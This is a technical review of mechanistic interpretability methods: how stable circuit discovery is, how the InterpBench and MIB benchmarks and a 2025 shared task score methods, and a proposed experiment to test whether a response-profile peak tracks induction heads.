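In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate that is based on a sample of prompts and should come with a measure of uncertainty. They studied EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients between two inputs, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

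Some of the uncertainty comes from variation across prompts, which is present even when effects are measured exactly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which approximates this effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To test how the choice of prompts affects circuits, researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

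| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows are not fully comparable because the paraphrase test left out one of the three tasks. The high overlap for paraphrases also differs from the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between templates, possibly because they compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits over whole datasets.

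The settings mattered even more in some cases. For the later-year task in the instruction-trained Llama model, one change of settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with a typical circuit, yet the error stayed at about 0.20, so the two were similarly good. On the name task, overlaps fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

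Méloux and colleagues corrupted the input of GPT-2 small with random noise at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5, and found that the circuit changed with the strength. The relative variation in circuit overlap was highest at about 0.2. A circuit found with one size of perturbation therefore needs a separate check before anyone compares it with measurements made at another.

Better estimates can remove part of the instability. EAP-IG gives each gradient on the path between the two inputs equal weight, as if the activation moved by the same amount in every step. Wu and colleagues correct this by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. If the activation moves by 0.9 in the first step and 0.1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5, EAP-IG gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, while the corrected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Circuits found on four separate samples of 1,000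 prompts overlapped at least as much with the corrected score as with EAP-IG, and often more.

This improvement supports Méloux and colleagues' caution that unstable results do not prove the circuit is undetermined, since some of the variation comes from small samples and approximation. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. The threshold can help decide when to add a warning, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that circuits with overlap well below 0.8 can still compute the same thing.

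### A checklist for circuit claims

Someone reading a claim about a circuit can check it against the following list. The first column gives what the researchers should report.

| Evidence to look for | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness with a stated ablation, metric and averaging method | The score collapses under another reasonable ablation, or when only the listed connections stay active |
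| Results for single prompts, including absolute gaps | The average looks good only because large errors in opposite directions cancel |
| Completeness under joint knockouts | The same knockout disables the circuit but leaves the model working |
| Minimality, tested with and without possible backups | A component has no effect in either case |
| A comparison with random circuits of the same size | Random circuits are about as faithful |
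| The effect of ablating the circuit on unrelated tasks | Those tasks suffer as much as the one under study |
| Causal scrubbing or a similar test of what the components compute | Supposedly harmless replacements destroy much of the performance |
| Attention patterns inside the isolated circuit | The heads attend to different tokens than they do in the full model |
| Transfer to new templates and other forms of the task | The circuit fails on prompts that the claim covers |
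| Repeated searches with new samples, settings and perturbation sizes | The searches return circuits that differ *and* do not work on each other's prompts |
| A deliberate search for a rival circuit | A rival with a different algorithm passes the same tests |

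## Benchmarks that already score circuit discovery

Existing benchmarks score the methods that find circuits either on models with a known circuit or by intervening on naturally trained models.

### Models with a known circuit

Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. It sets the weights to make particular heads and MLPs carry out each step of a program, so the circuit is known with certainty. But the resulting models are unusual because most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task.

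In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out programs of this kind. Of the collection's 86 models, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the name-task circuit from GPT-2 small.

Suppose a program reports what fraction of the tokens are x. It first marks each x and then averages the marks. Training a transformer to work the same way would involve these steps:

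1. Assign each step of the program to a head or an MLP in the transformer. Some heads get no step.
2. Choose two inputs, such as "x a x x" and "a a x a". Run the program on "x a x x", but use the marks from "a a x a". The program now reports 1/4 instead of 3/4.
3. Make the same replacement in the transformer, at the component that should do the marking, and penalise any difference between its output and the program's.
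4. Replace the activation of a component that has no step, and penalise any departure from the correct answer, 3/4.
5. Train the transformer to give the correct answer without any replacement.

Gupta and colleagues added the fourth step to an existing technique called interchange intervention training. Components outside the intended circuit still affected the output under the original technique, but had little effect once this step was added. They trained the main models until both kinds of replacement gave the right result on every validation input.

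The fourth step still lets a component outside the circuit contribute a constant, because a constant is the same on both inputs. This may explain why only the intended components mattered when the researchers replaced activations with averages, while others also mattered when they used zeros. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct. In a compiled model, Miller and colleagues also found that the results depended on the type of ablation.

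### Scoring a method against the answer

A discovery method scores each connection, and the benchmark compares these scores with the true circuit. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If the true connections score 0.9 and 0.4, and the false ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the true connection scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5.

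Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 models. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC result was better than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients, but plain edge attribution patching did badly.

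That last result may be due more to the models than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had continued until the replacements worked perfectly.

### The circuit track of MIB

MIB, which Mueller and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, mainly scores circuits in naturally trained models. It also has a separate track for locating variables inside activations. The circuit track uses four tasks:

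- The name task.
- Addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the prompt has just described as brown.
- Multiple-choice science questions from school exams, in an easy and a challenging set.

MIB uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It includes only model-task combinations in which the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

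Every prompt has a fixed partner, called a counterfactual input, that leads to a different answer. To test a circuit, the benchmark runs the model on the original prompt and gives everything outside the circuit its activation from the partner. Let m be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the partner's answer, averaged over prompts. Faithfulness is then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

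where C is the circuit, N the full model and ∅ an empty circuit. The score is 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 if it matches the full model.

Part of the data is private. The private test set for the name task uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The simple multiple-choice task has 110 training prompts and 50 prompts in each test set, far fewer than the other tasks, so its scores are less certain.

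### Why there are two scores

MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, because it is meant to judge a method and a single faithfulness value describes only one circuit. It summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

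Mueller and colleagues distinguish two aims of faithfulness tests, and each score matches one. CPR suits finding the components that make the model good at a task, and CMD suits reproducing the model's behaviour, including its failures. The scores differ because a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model, which may happen if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

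The following invented rankings show the effect.

| Ranking of connections | f up to 10% | f at 20% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model at every size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Leaves harmful connections until last | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.95 |
| Works only when it includes everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last row is close to what a random ranking achieves, so a CPR near 0.25 means that a method has found almost nothing.

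MIB builds different circuits for CPR and CMD. It ranks connections by their signed scores for CPR and by the absolute values of those scores for CMD, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. On the name task in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. If both scores came from the same set of circuits, CMD couldn't be much smaller than the difference between CPR and 1. A method with good values for both has therefore not necessarily found one circuit that is good in both ways.

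Both areas also depend mostly on large circuits. Sizes from 50% to 100% account for half of the area, while all sizes up to 10% account for less than a tenth. Researchers usually want small circuits, and methods can differ greatly at small sizes. In the four larger Pythia models that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to be comparably faithful.

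Since nobody knows the best possible curve for a natural model, MIB also includes an InterpBench model and scores methods on it by AUROC.

### How the methods rank

Arad and colleagues give the following CPR values. "Connections" and "components" refer to what the method scores.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, connections | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
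| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, components | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Exact patching takes too much computation for the larger models, and it was the best of these methods only on GPT-2 small. Averaging gradients over inputs helped most on the name task in Qwen, where plain attribution patching did about as well as a random ranking. The gap on GPT-2 small disappears when measured by CMD, with plain attribution patching and both versions of EAP-IG scoring 0.03.

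Scoring connections generally worked better than scoring whole components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives an average CMD of 0.41 for integrated gradients over components on the Llama tasks. The corresponding average for connections, with gradients averaged over inputs, is about 0.10.

Mueller and colleagues also found good results for a method that learns which connections to keep. Information flow routes, which divide each component's input among its sources so that the shares sum to 1, did not perform well. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) got clearly weaker results with them than with EAP-IG.

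### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a public contest on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how a circuit is built from them. They recalculated the scores on ten resampled datasets and found that 9.1% of connections changed sign on the name task in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% on multiple choice in Qwen. Their bootstrapping method drops connections whose sign is uncertain. On the validation data, it raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task but worsened CMD in four. On the name task in Qwen, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

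For CMD, they instead reserved part of the circuit for connections with positive scores. They also replaced the usual greedy search, which works backwards from the output, with integer programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals rose significantly, but faithfulness hardly improved. On the test data, CMD for the name task in GPT-2 small fell only from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that inaccurate scores limit faithfulness, since a better search still selects connections using those scores.

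Mondorf and colleagues combined methods in three ways. They averaged the scores from three versions of edge attribution patching, used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a slower method that learns which connections to keep, and then averaged all four sets of scores. The table above shows the average results of these three combinations on the private data.

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
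| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Average of three versions | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| EAP-IG followed by learning | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 1.83 |

The combination improved CPR but not CMD. The remaining team's method, which scored whole paths from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best one depends on the metric. They did not compare how much computation the methods needed.

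Small differences in these results need caution. The baseline values in the contest's findings match those that Mondorf and colleagues list for the public test data, while the entrants' values come from the private data. Mondorf and colleagues also could not reproduce the published baselines exactly. On the name task in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 in the findings and 5.62 in Nikankin and colleagues' own baseline, a difference much larger than any improvement they report.

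### The leaderboard in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the contest. In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in *Matryoshka attribution* that their method ranked first, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private data, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

Their method learns a ranking of connections. At each step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-ranked connections, and moves the rest towards their activations on the partner prompt. It then measures the result and adjusts the ranking to improve it. Because the size varies between steps, one training run yields circuits of every size.

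A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference relative to the empty circuit was, on average over circuit sizes, 5.6 times the full model's. The circuits are therefore very good at the task, but their average CMD would be at least 4.6, far worse than a random ranking's, so they are poor copies of the model.

Arora and colleagues themselves point out this weakness of CPR, along with its emphasis on large circuits. They propose a measure, compactness, based on how often a circuit prefers the right answer over the partner's. It gives equal weight to equal ratios of size, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. Because it counts only which answer the circuit prefers, a circuit gains no extra credit for a larger logit difference than the model's. Their method did well on this measure too, so its lead does not come only from large logit differences.

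In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues) compared the Matryoshka circuits with circuits from its own method, JuntaLearner, using whole components. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, mostly because they exceeded the full model. Average CMD was about 0.92 for the Matryoshka circuits and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. However, the Matryoshka circuits were again ahead in faithfulness on a score that ignores any excess and emphasises small circuits.

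Vaidyanathan and colleagues also added two tests that MIB lacks. The first measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit's activations are replaced with those from the partner prompt. The second subtracts the average drop on other tasks from the drop on the target task. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG with signed scores matched the best methods on the first test in four of five tasks, but in three tasks the average drop on other tasks was larger than the drop on the target task. The same heads ranked highly for different tasks.

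### Do patching scores favour patching methods?

MIB tests circuits by replacing activations with those from a partner prompt. A method that estimates the effect of the same replacement may therefore have an advantage, whether or not it finds the model's real mechanism.

Several results support this objection. Attribution patching had a lower (better) CMD with partner activations than with averages in every combination that Arad and colleagues list, but the benchmark's test also uses partner activations. On the model with a known circuit, averages did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.73 for partner activations. EAP-IG with gradients averaged over inputs, one of the best methods on natural models, scored only 0.71 there. Because this is a single small model, the reversal is a reason for caution but not a refutation.

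Methods that estimate patching effects more accurately tend to score better. The five-step correction by Zhang and Wang beat both attribution patching and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six MIB settings. Methods also do best on the test that resembles their training. Matryoshka attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself, as a removal test does. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka beat JuntaLearner's default version on faithfulness in eight but lost to it on removal in twelve.

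One reply is that MIB patches many connections together, while most methods estimate each connection's effect separately. EAP-IG beat exact patching on both Qwen tasks, which shouldn't happen if agreement with single patches were enough. Success also doesn't seem to require gradients. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that uses the geometry of the model's representations and achieves CPR and CMD comparable to those of attribution patching and EAP-IG.

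A circuit is a claim about causes, so testing it requires some intervention, but that doesn't justify relying on one kind of replacement. The InterpBench model is only a partial safeguard, because its training used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit. A fairer comparison would also score circuits by replacing activations with averages, or with activations from partner prompts that differ in other ways.

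### Artificial circuits and short tasks

Circuits that researchers train into a model may differ from those that develop naturally. Gupta and colleagues offer evidence that theirs are reasonably realistic. In an example they plot, the weights have nearly the same distribution as in a naturally trained model. They also ran ACDC on compiled, InterpBench and naturally trained models for 11 tasks and removed the components it excluded. The InterpBench models' accuracy then followed that of the natural models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did.

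Each InterpBench model is very small and performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models can't be trusted on large ones. Their argument is less convincing for plain attribution patching, which may have failed because of the unusually small gradients. Success on a small model is also only weak evidence that a method will work on a large one.

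MIB's natural models avoid this problem, but the tasks are narrow. The prompts are short, mostly follow templates, and need only one token to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The science questions are more varied, but all have the same four-choice format. The private data uses new names, which tests whether a circuit works for other words, but not whether it works for other sentence forms. Arora and colleagues added tests of subject-verb agreement and more arithmetic, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues added induction and keeping track of objects. These widen the range, but the added tasks are also short and controlled.

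Nobody appears to have submitted a response measurement like Luick's to MIB or tested one on InterpBench. The closest entries are the variants of attribution patching, which also use local slopes. MIB has no induction task, and Luick measured only one of MIB's models, Gemma-2-2B.

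## Testing response measurements against the requirements of a benchmark

The requirements behind circuit benchmarks also apply to Luick's measurement. The table lists six of them.

| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An independently known answer | Unmet | Nobody knows the full induction circuit of any of the three models |
| Enough resolution to tell right components from wrong ones | Unmet for heads | The profile has one value per sublayer, and every attention sublayer has at least eight heads |
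| Specificity | Partly met | The offset separates induction from same-token matching, but not one induction circuit from another |
| Causal relevance to the output | Untested | Luick measured the residual stream, not the predictions |
| Stability across settings | Partly met | The peak holds over a range of perturbation sizes, but Luick tried only one repeat length and one kind of perturbation |
| Reach beyond random repeated tokens | Untested | Luick used no other text |

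The lack of a known correct answer is the easiest gap to fill, because small models with known circuits exist. Baker and colleagues checked their data-perturbation method on one such model, and InterpBench contains many more.

Resolution is a harder problem, because Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and the profile gives only 26 increments for attention. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, scored this model's heads for induction based on their attention. Head 0 in layer 15 scored 0.94, the highest in the model, while head 5 in the same layer scored 0.00. A circuit that included the wrong head from the same layer would fit Luick's profile as well as a circuit with the right one.

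### Where other methods place the induction heads

Published data allow one direct check. If the profiles reflect induction, they should change at the layers where other methods find induction heads. The best data for this check are from Gemma-2-2B. The table numbers layers and heads from 0, and ℓ is Luick's sublayer count.

| Layer | ℓ after attention | What Adler and colleagues list | What Luick observed |
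|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1 to 13 | Five heads that attend to a token's own earlier copy | Peak at offset 64 in the early layers |
| 4 | 9 | Head 4, induction score 0.33 | No notable jump |
| 6 | 13 | No induction head | Jump in the response at offset 63 |
| 15 | 31 | Head 0, induction score 0.94 | Peak starts moving from 64 to 63 |
| 17 | 35 | Head 3, induction score 0.37 | Peak still moving |
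| 22 | 45 | Head 4, induction score 0.35 | Jump in the response at offset 63 |

The locations of the heads broadly match the position of the peak. Same-token heads appear in early layers, where the peak is at 64, and the strongest induction head is at the start of the region where the peak moves to 63. One same-token head is in the first layer, which supports Luick's view that matching identical tokens does not require several layers.

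The details agree less well. Luick reports no notable jump at layer 15, although that layer has a very high-scoring head. The heads in layers 4 and 22 have almost the same score, but only layer 22 has a jump. The jump in layer 6 has no published explanation. Adler and colleagues list a head there that attends to a token's own earlier copy, but when the offset is 63, that copy comes before the perturbed token, so the head cannot pick up the perturbation from it. Another, unlisted head in layer 6 may be responsible, because the published induction scores cover only the fifteen heads whose behaviour differs most from their average.

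Some agreement would also occur by chance. If these four heads were placed in layers at random, the strongest would fall in layers 15 to 19 about one time in five, and at least one of the other three would fall in layer 6 or 22 about as often. A profile that changes near the middle of a model will also often seem to match, because induction heads tend to be there.

For GPT-2-XL, there is little data beyond one named head. In a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum identified head 20 in layer 21 as an apparent induction head, using a passage of Harry Potter with its first paragraph repeated. That layer corresponds to ℓ = 43, inside the range of 30 to 60 where Luick's peak moves. But this range covers 15 of the model's 48 layers, so a randomly chosen layer would fall inside it almost a third of the time.

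*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scored the heads of 12 models, including GPT-2-XL, on repeated random tokens. Most induction heads were in the early-middle layers, which broadly fits Luick's range. The paper plots the layers of these heads for GPT-2-XL but does not list the individual heads.

The comparison for Llama-3.2-3B is too loose to support a conclusion. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, give a mean layer of 15.7 for the top 3% of induction heads, or about ℓ = 32. They scored heads by attention to the labels in prompts with eight worked examples, not on repeated random tokens. Heads spread evenly over the model's 28 layers would have a mean of 13.5, so the reported mean is weak evidence of where the heads cluster. Luick's peak also moves several times in the early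 layers of this model, so there is no single region to compare with that mean.

No published study appears to report exact patching effects for every head on repeated random tokens in any of the three models. The comparison therefore relies almost entirely on attention, which shows which positions a head reads from but not how much the model depends on that head.

### Removal methods can disagree

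Removing heads would provide better evidence, but the result can depend on the removal method. An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested which head in layer 12 drives one feature. The feature is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, and it is active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time.

| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature with zero ablation | Change with mean ablation |
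|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looked like the clear source of the feature under zero ablation, but no head in the layer did under mean ablation. Head 6 had the largest effect in that layer on the model's copying accuracy, so even with zero ablation, the leading head for the feature was not the leading head for the behaviour.

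The experiment covered one layer and one feature, and the effect sizes come from a single run. It did not include head 0 in layer 15, the model's strongest induction head by attention. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of zero and mean ablation for that head.

### Two circuits with the same peak

Suppose that perturbing a token in the first copy changes the vector an induction head later reads there by d. If the head gives that token an attention weight of w and multiplies what it reads by a matrix M, its output 63 positions later changes by

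w M d

provided w stays the same. With w = 0.9, a change d of length 0.1 and a matrix that halves every vector, the response is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045.

This calculation does not depend on how the head found the token. The table compares the two proposed induction circuits on the sequence A B … A, with B as the perturbed token.

| | Previous-token circuit | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| What the earlier head does | Copies A's identity to the first B | Copies the first A's position to the second A |
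| How the induction head finds B | From A's identity in B's key | From the position in the second A's query |
| Attention weight on B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Response at offset 63 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

In both circuits, the information used for matching comes from A, so perturbing B hardly changes the attention weight. If the two circuits' induction heads are also in the same layer, the responses at offset 63 appear at the same depth.

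The earlier heads should show up at different offsets, 1 for the previous-token head and 64 for the head that copies a position. But a large model can contain both kinds of head for other purposes, so telling the two circuits apart still requires path patching into the induction head's keys and queries.

Pointer arithmetic is a more serious rival explanation in GPT-2-XL than in the other two models, because GPT-2-XL has position information in its residual stream. Adler and colleagues found early heads in GPT-2 small that write this information back into the residual stream in a new form. They found no such group of heads in Gemma-2-2B, which, like Llama-3.2-3B, adds position information only when its heads compute attention.

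Other mechanisms could produce the peak in any of the models. Replacing M with −M gives a head that suppresses the copied token, which is the correct prediction, yet C_Δ is still 0.045. A head that always attends 63 tokens back would also produce the peak on Luick's sequences, without matching any tokens. Such a head may be unlikely, but tests with a single repeat length cannot rule it out.

The offset distinguishes some mechanisms. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) describes anti-induction, in which a model retrieves the token before an earlier occurrence of the current token. In A B C D A B C D, an anti-induction head at the second B would retrieve the first A, five positions back. With a repeat length of 64, the head should produce a response at offset 65, and another at offset 64 because it reads A's identity from the first B.

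A circuit that cannot produce a peak at 63 is therefore probably wrong or incomplete, but matching the profile does not show that a circuit is correct.

### Random tokens and meaningful text

Luick's sequences test only one way of copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues separated token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. To find concept heads, they patched a head's output into a new text and checked whether it made a word's later tokens more likely, as well as the next token.

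In Llama-2-7B, removing the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, while removing the concept heads destroyed its ability to translate. Removing either group had little effect on copying English words, because the other group could still do it. Random tokens have no shared meaning to copy, so Luick's profile probably reflects only the token heads. A circuit that fits this profile could therefore leave out the concept heads, which the model also uses on ordinary text.

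The response measurement might separate the two routes. Concept heads attend to the last token of a word. If a tokenizer splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", a token head at the preceding word attends to "card" in the earlier copy, at an offset of T0 − 1, while a concept head attends to "inals", at T0 − 2. On text with many long words, part of the peak should therefore move to smaller offsets. This prediction follows from the attention patterns, and nobody appears to have tested it.

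Ordinary text also contains tokens that occur many times with different successors, whereas nearly every token in Luick's sequences has only one earlier copy. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) examined sequences in which the right successor depends on the context. The induction heads that learned from the sequence which successor to attend to were in later layers than those that did not. A profile from random tokens may therefore put induction at the wrong depth for such text.

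On ordinary text, the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B also does little that is specific to the context. Adler and colleagues measured how far each head's output departs from what its average attention predicts, and this head ranked 203rd of 208.

A perfect benchmark for induction might not cover in-context learning, the broader ability that Luick links to induction. Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the heads that carry a summary of the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed in-context learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did.

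### A suggested test

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Luick's peak depends on induction heads. The following protocol is a suggestion for one.

The test would start with small models whose induction circuits are known. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) traced the circuit in a suitable two-layer model. It has three previous-token heads, each of which can support at least one of the strongest induction heads on its own. A second model should use pointer arithmetic for induction, which experimenters could impose with the training method behind InterpBench. They would check both circuits by path patching, then measure the response in each.

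In such shallow models, normalisation prevents Luick's perturbation from affecting the first layer. The experimenters should therefore repeat the measurement with a perturbation at right angles to the token's vector.

The test on Gemma-2-2B would have these steps:

1. Score all 208 heads by their attention to the induction target on one set of random sequences. Use different sequences for everything that follows.
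2. Measure the response with repeat lengths of 32, 64 and 96. An induction peak should move to offsets 31, 63 and 95.
3. Remove the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 highest-scoring heads, replacing their outputs with averages in one version and with outputs from other sequences in another. Use the same replacements in the perturbed and unperturbed runs.
4. For each set, remove 20 random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers, choosing only heads with low induction scores.
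5. Record both the height of the peak and the logit of the correct next token. The runs already produce the logits, so this requires no extra computation.

Two earlier ablation studies suggest refinements. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) excludes the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from its random control sets. Gemma-2-2B has too few heads for that rule, but an experimenter could exclude the top half. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) also ran a version that blocked only each head's induction attention pattern instead of removing the whole head. Adding that version would show whether the peak depends on the pattern or on something else the head does.

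Perturbing eight positions per sequence would be enough for a first attempt. Five set sizes, two kinds of replacement and 21 sets of heads make 210 conditions. With 32 sequences per condition and nine runs per sequence, the removal experiment takes 60,480 runs at one repeat length, about 15 times as many as Luick's measurement at one ε.

Removing a head here means holding its output constant, which stops it from passing on any disturbance. An induction head attends to the perturbed token by definition, so removing it will almost certainly change the response at offset 63. A lower peak is therefore not enough by itself, and the experimenter also needs to check whether the peak and the copying fall together as they remove more heads.

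Removing a small set of heads may not stop the copying. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed a whole group of closely connected heads, including name movers as well as all five induction heads, and this reduced copying in GPT-2 small by 94.7%. If 16 heads are too few in Gemma-2-2B, the experimenter should continue with larger sets.

### Comparing the rankings

The same setup can show whether response measurements identify the right heads. To rank heads by response, an experimenter would repeat each perturbed run with one head held at its unperturbed output and record how far the peak falls. This blocks the disturbance in that head without otherwise changing what the head does. With eight positions and 32 sequences, testing all 208 heads takes 53,248 runs.

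The experimenter would then rank the heads by attribution patching and by exact patching in both directions, using the logit difference between the right token and the token from a swapped prompt. Two random lists of ten heads out of 208 have about 0.5 heads in common on average, so an overlap of five or more would be far above chance.

The ranking also has to agree with exact patching better than plain induction scores do, since those scores need only one run per sequence. If both agree with it equally well, the response measurement adds nothing for finding heads, though it might still help show how information moves between layers.

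### Controls without repetition

Three kinds of control text would show whether the peak depends on repetition:

- 128 random tokens with no second copy should give no peak at 63. A peak there would point to a head that attends at a fixed distance.
- A second copy with its tokens in random order keeps the matching tokens but removes the sequence. It should give no peak at 63 or 64.
- Ordinary paragraphs, once with a repeat and once followed by a different paragraph, would test whether the result extends to meaningful text.

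The experimenter should measure the peak's height relative to nearby offsets, such as 55 to 60. Dividing each layer's values by their maximum would create a peak of height 1 even in a control with no real peak.

### Which outcomes would support or sink the proposal

Experimenters should set the pass marks before seeing the results, because a partial match is easy to interpret as either a success or a failure. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested a newer circuit method on the later-year task in GPT-2 small. The method found relevant features, but the highest-ranked one promoted large numbers with no clear dependence on the year in the prompt. A comparison with that year would have to depend on it, so whether the method succeeded depends on the standard used.

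The head-removal test can reasonably count as passed if removing the induction heads lowers both the peak and the copying more than removing any of the 20 random sets of heads does.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The peak and the copying fall together, and random sets have little effect | Supports the peak as a reference measurement for induction |
| Small models with different circuits have clearly different profiles | Supports using the profile to test proposed circuits |
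| The response ranking agrees with exact patching better than attention scores do | Supports using the response to find heads |
| The copying disappears but the peak remains, or the reverse | Sinks the claim that the peak tracks the behaviour |
| Random sets lower the peak as much as induction heads do | Sinks the claim that the peak depends on induction heads |
| The peak stays at 63 when the repeat length changes, or appears without repetition | Sinks the interpretation of the peak as induction |
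| Models with different circuits have the same profile | Sinks the profile as a test between those circuits, though it may still detect induction |
| Neither the peak nor the copying falls | Inconclusive until the experimenter removes more heads |

The repeat-length test and the controls should come first. They don't require removing any heads, take little more computation than Luick's original experiment, and could rule out the induction interpretation before anyone starts the larger runs.
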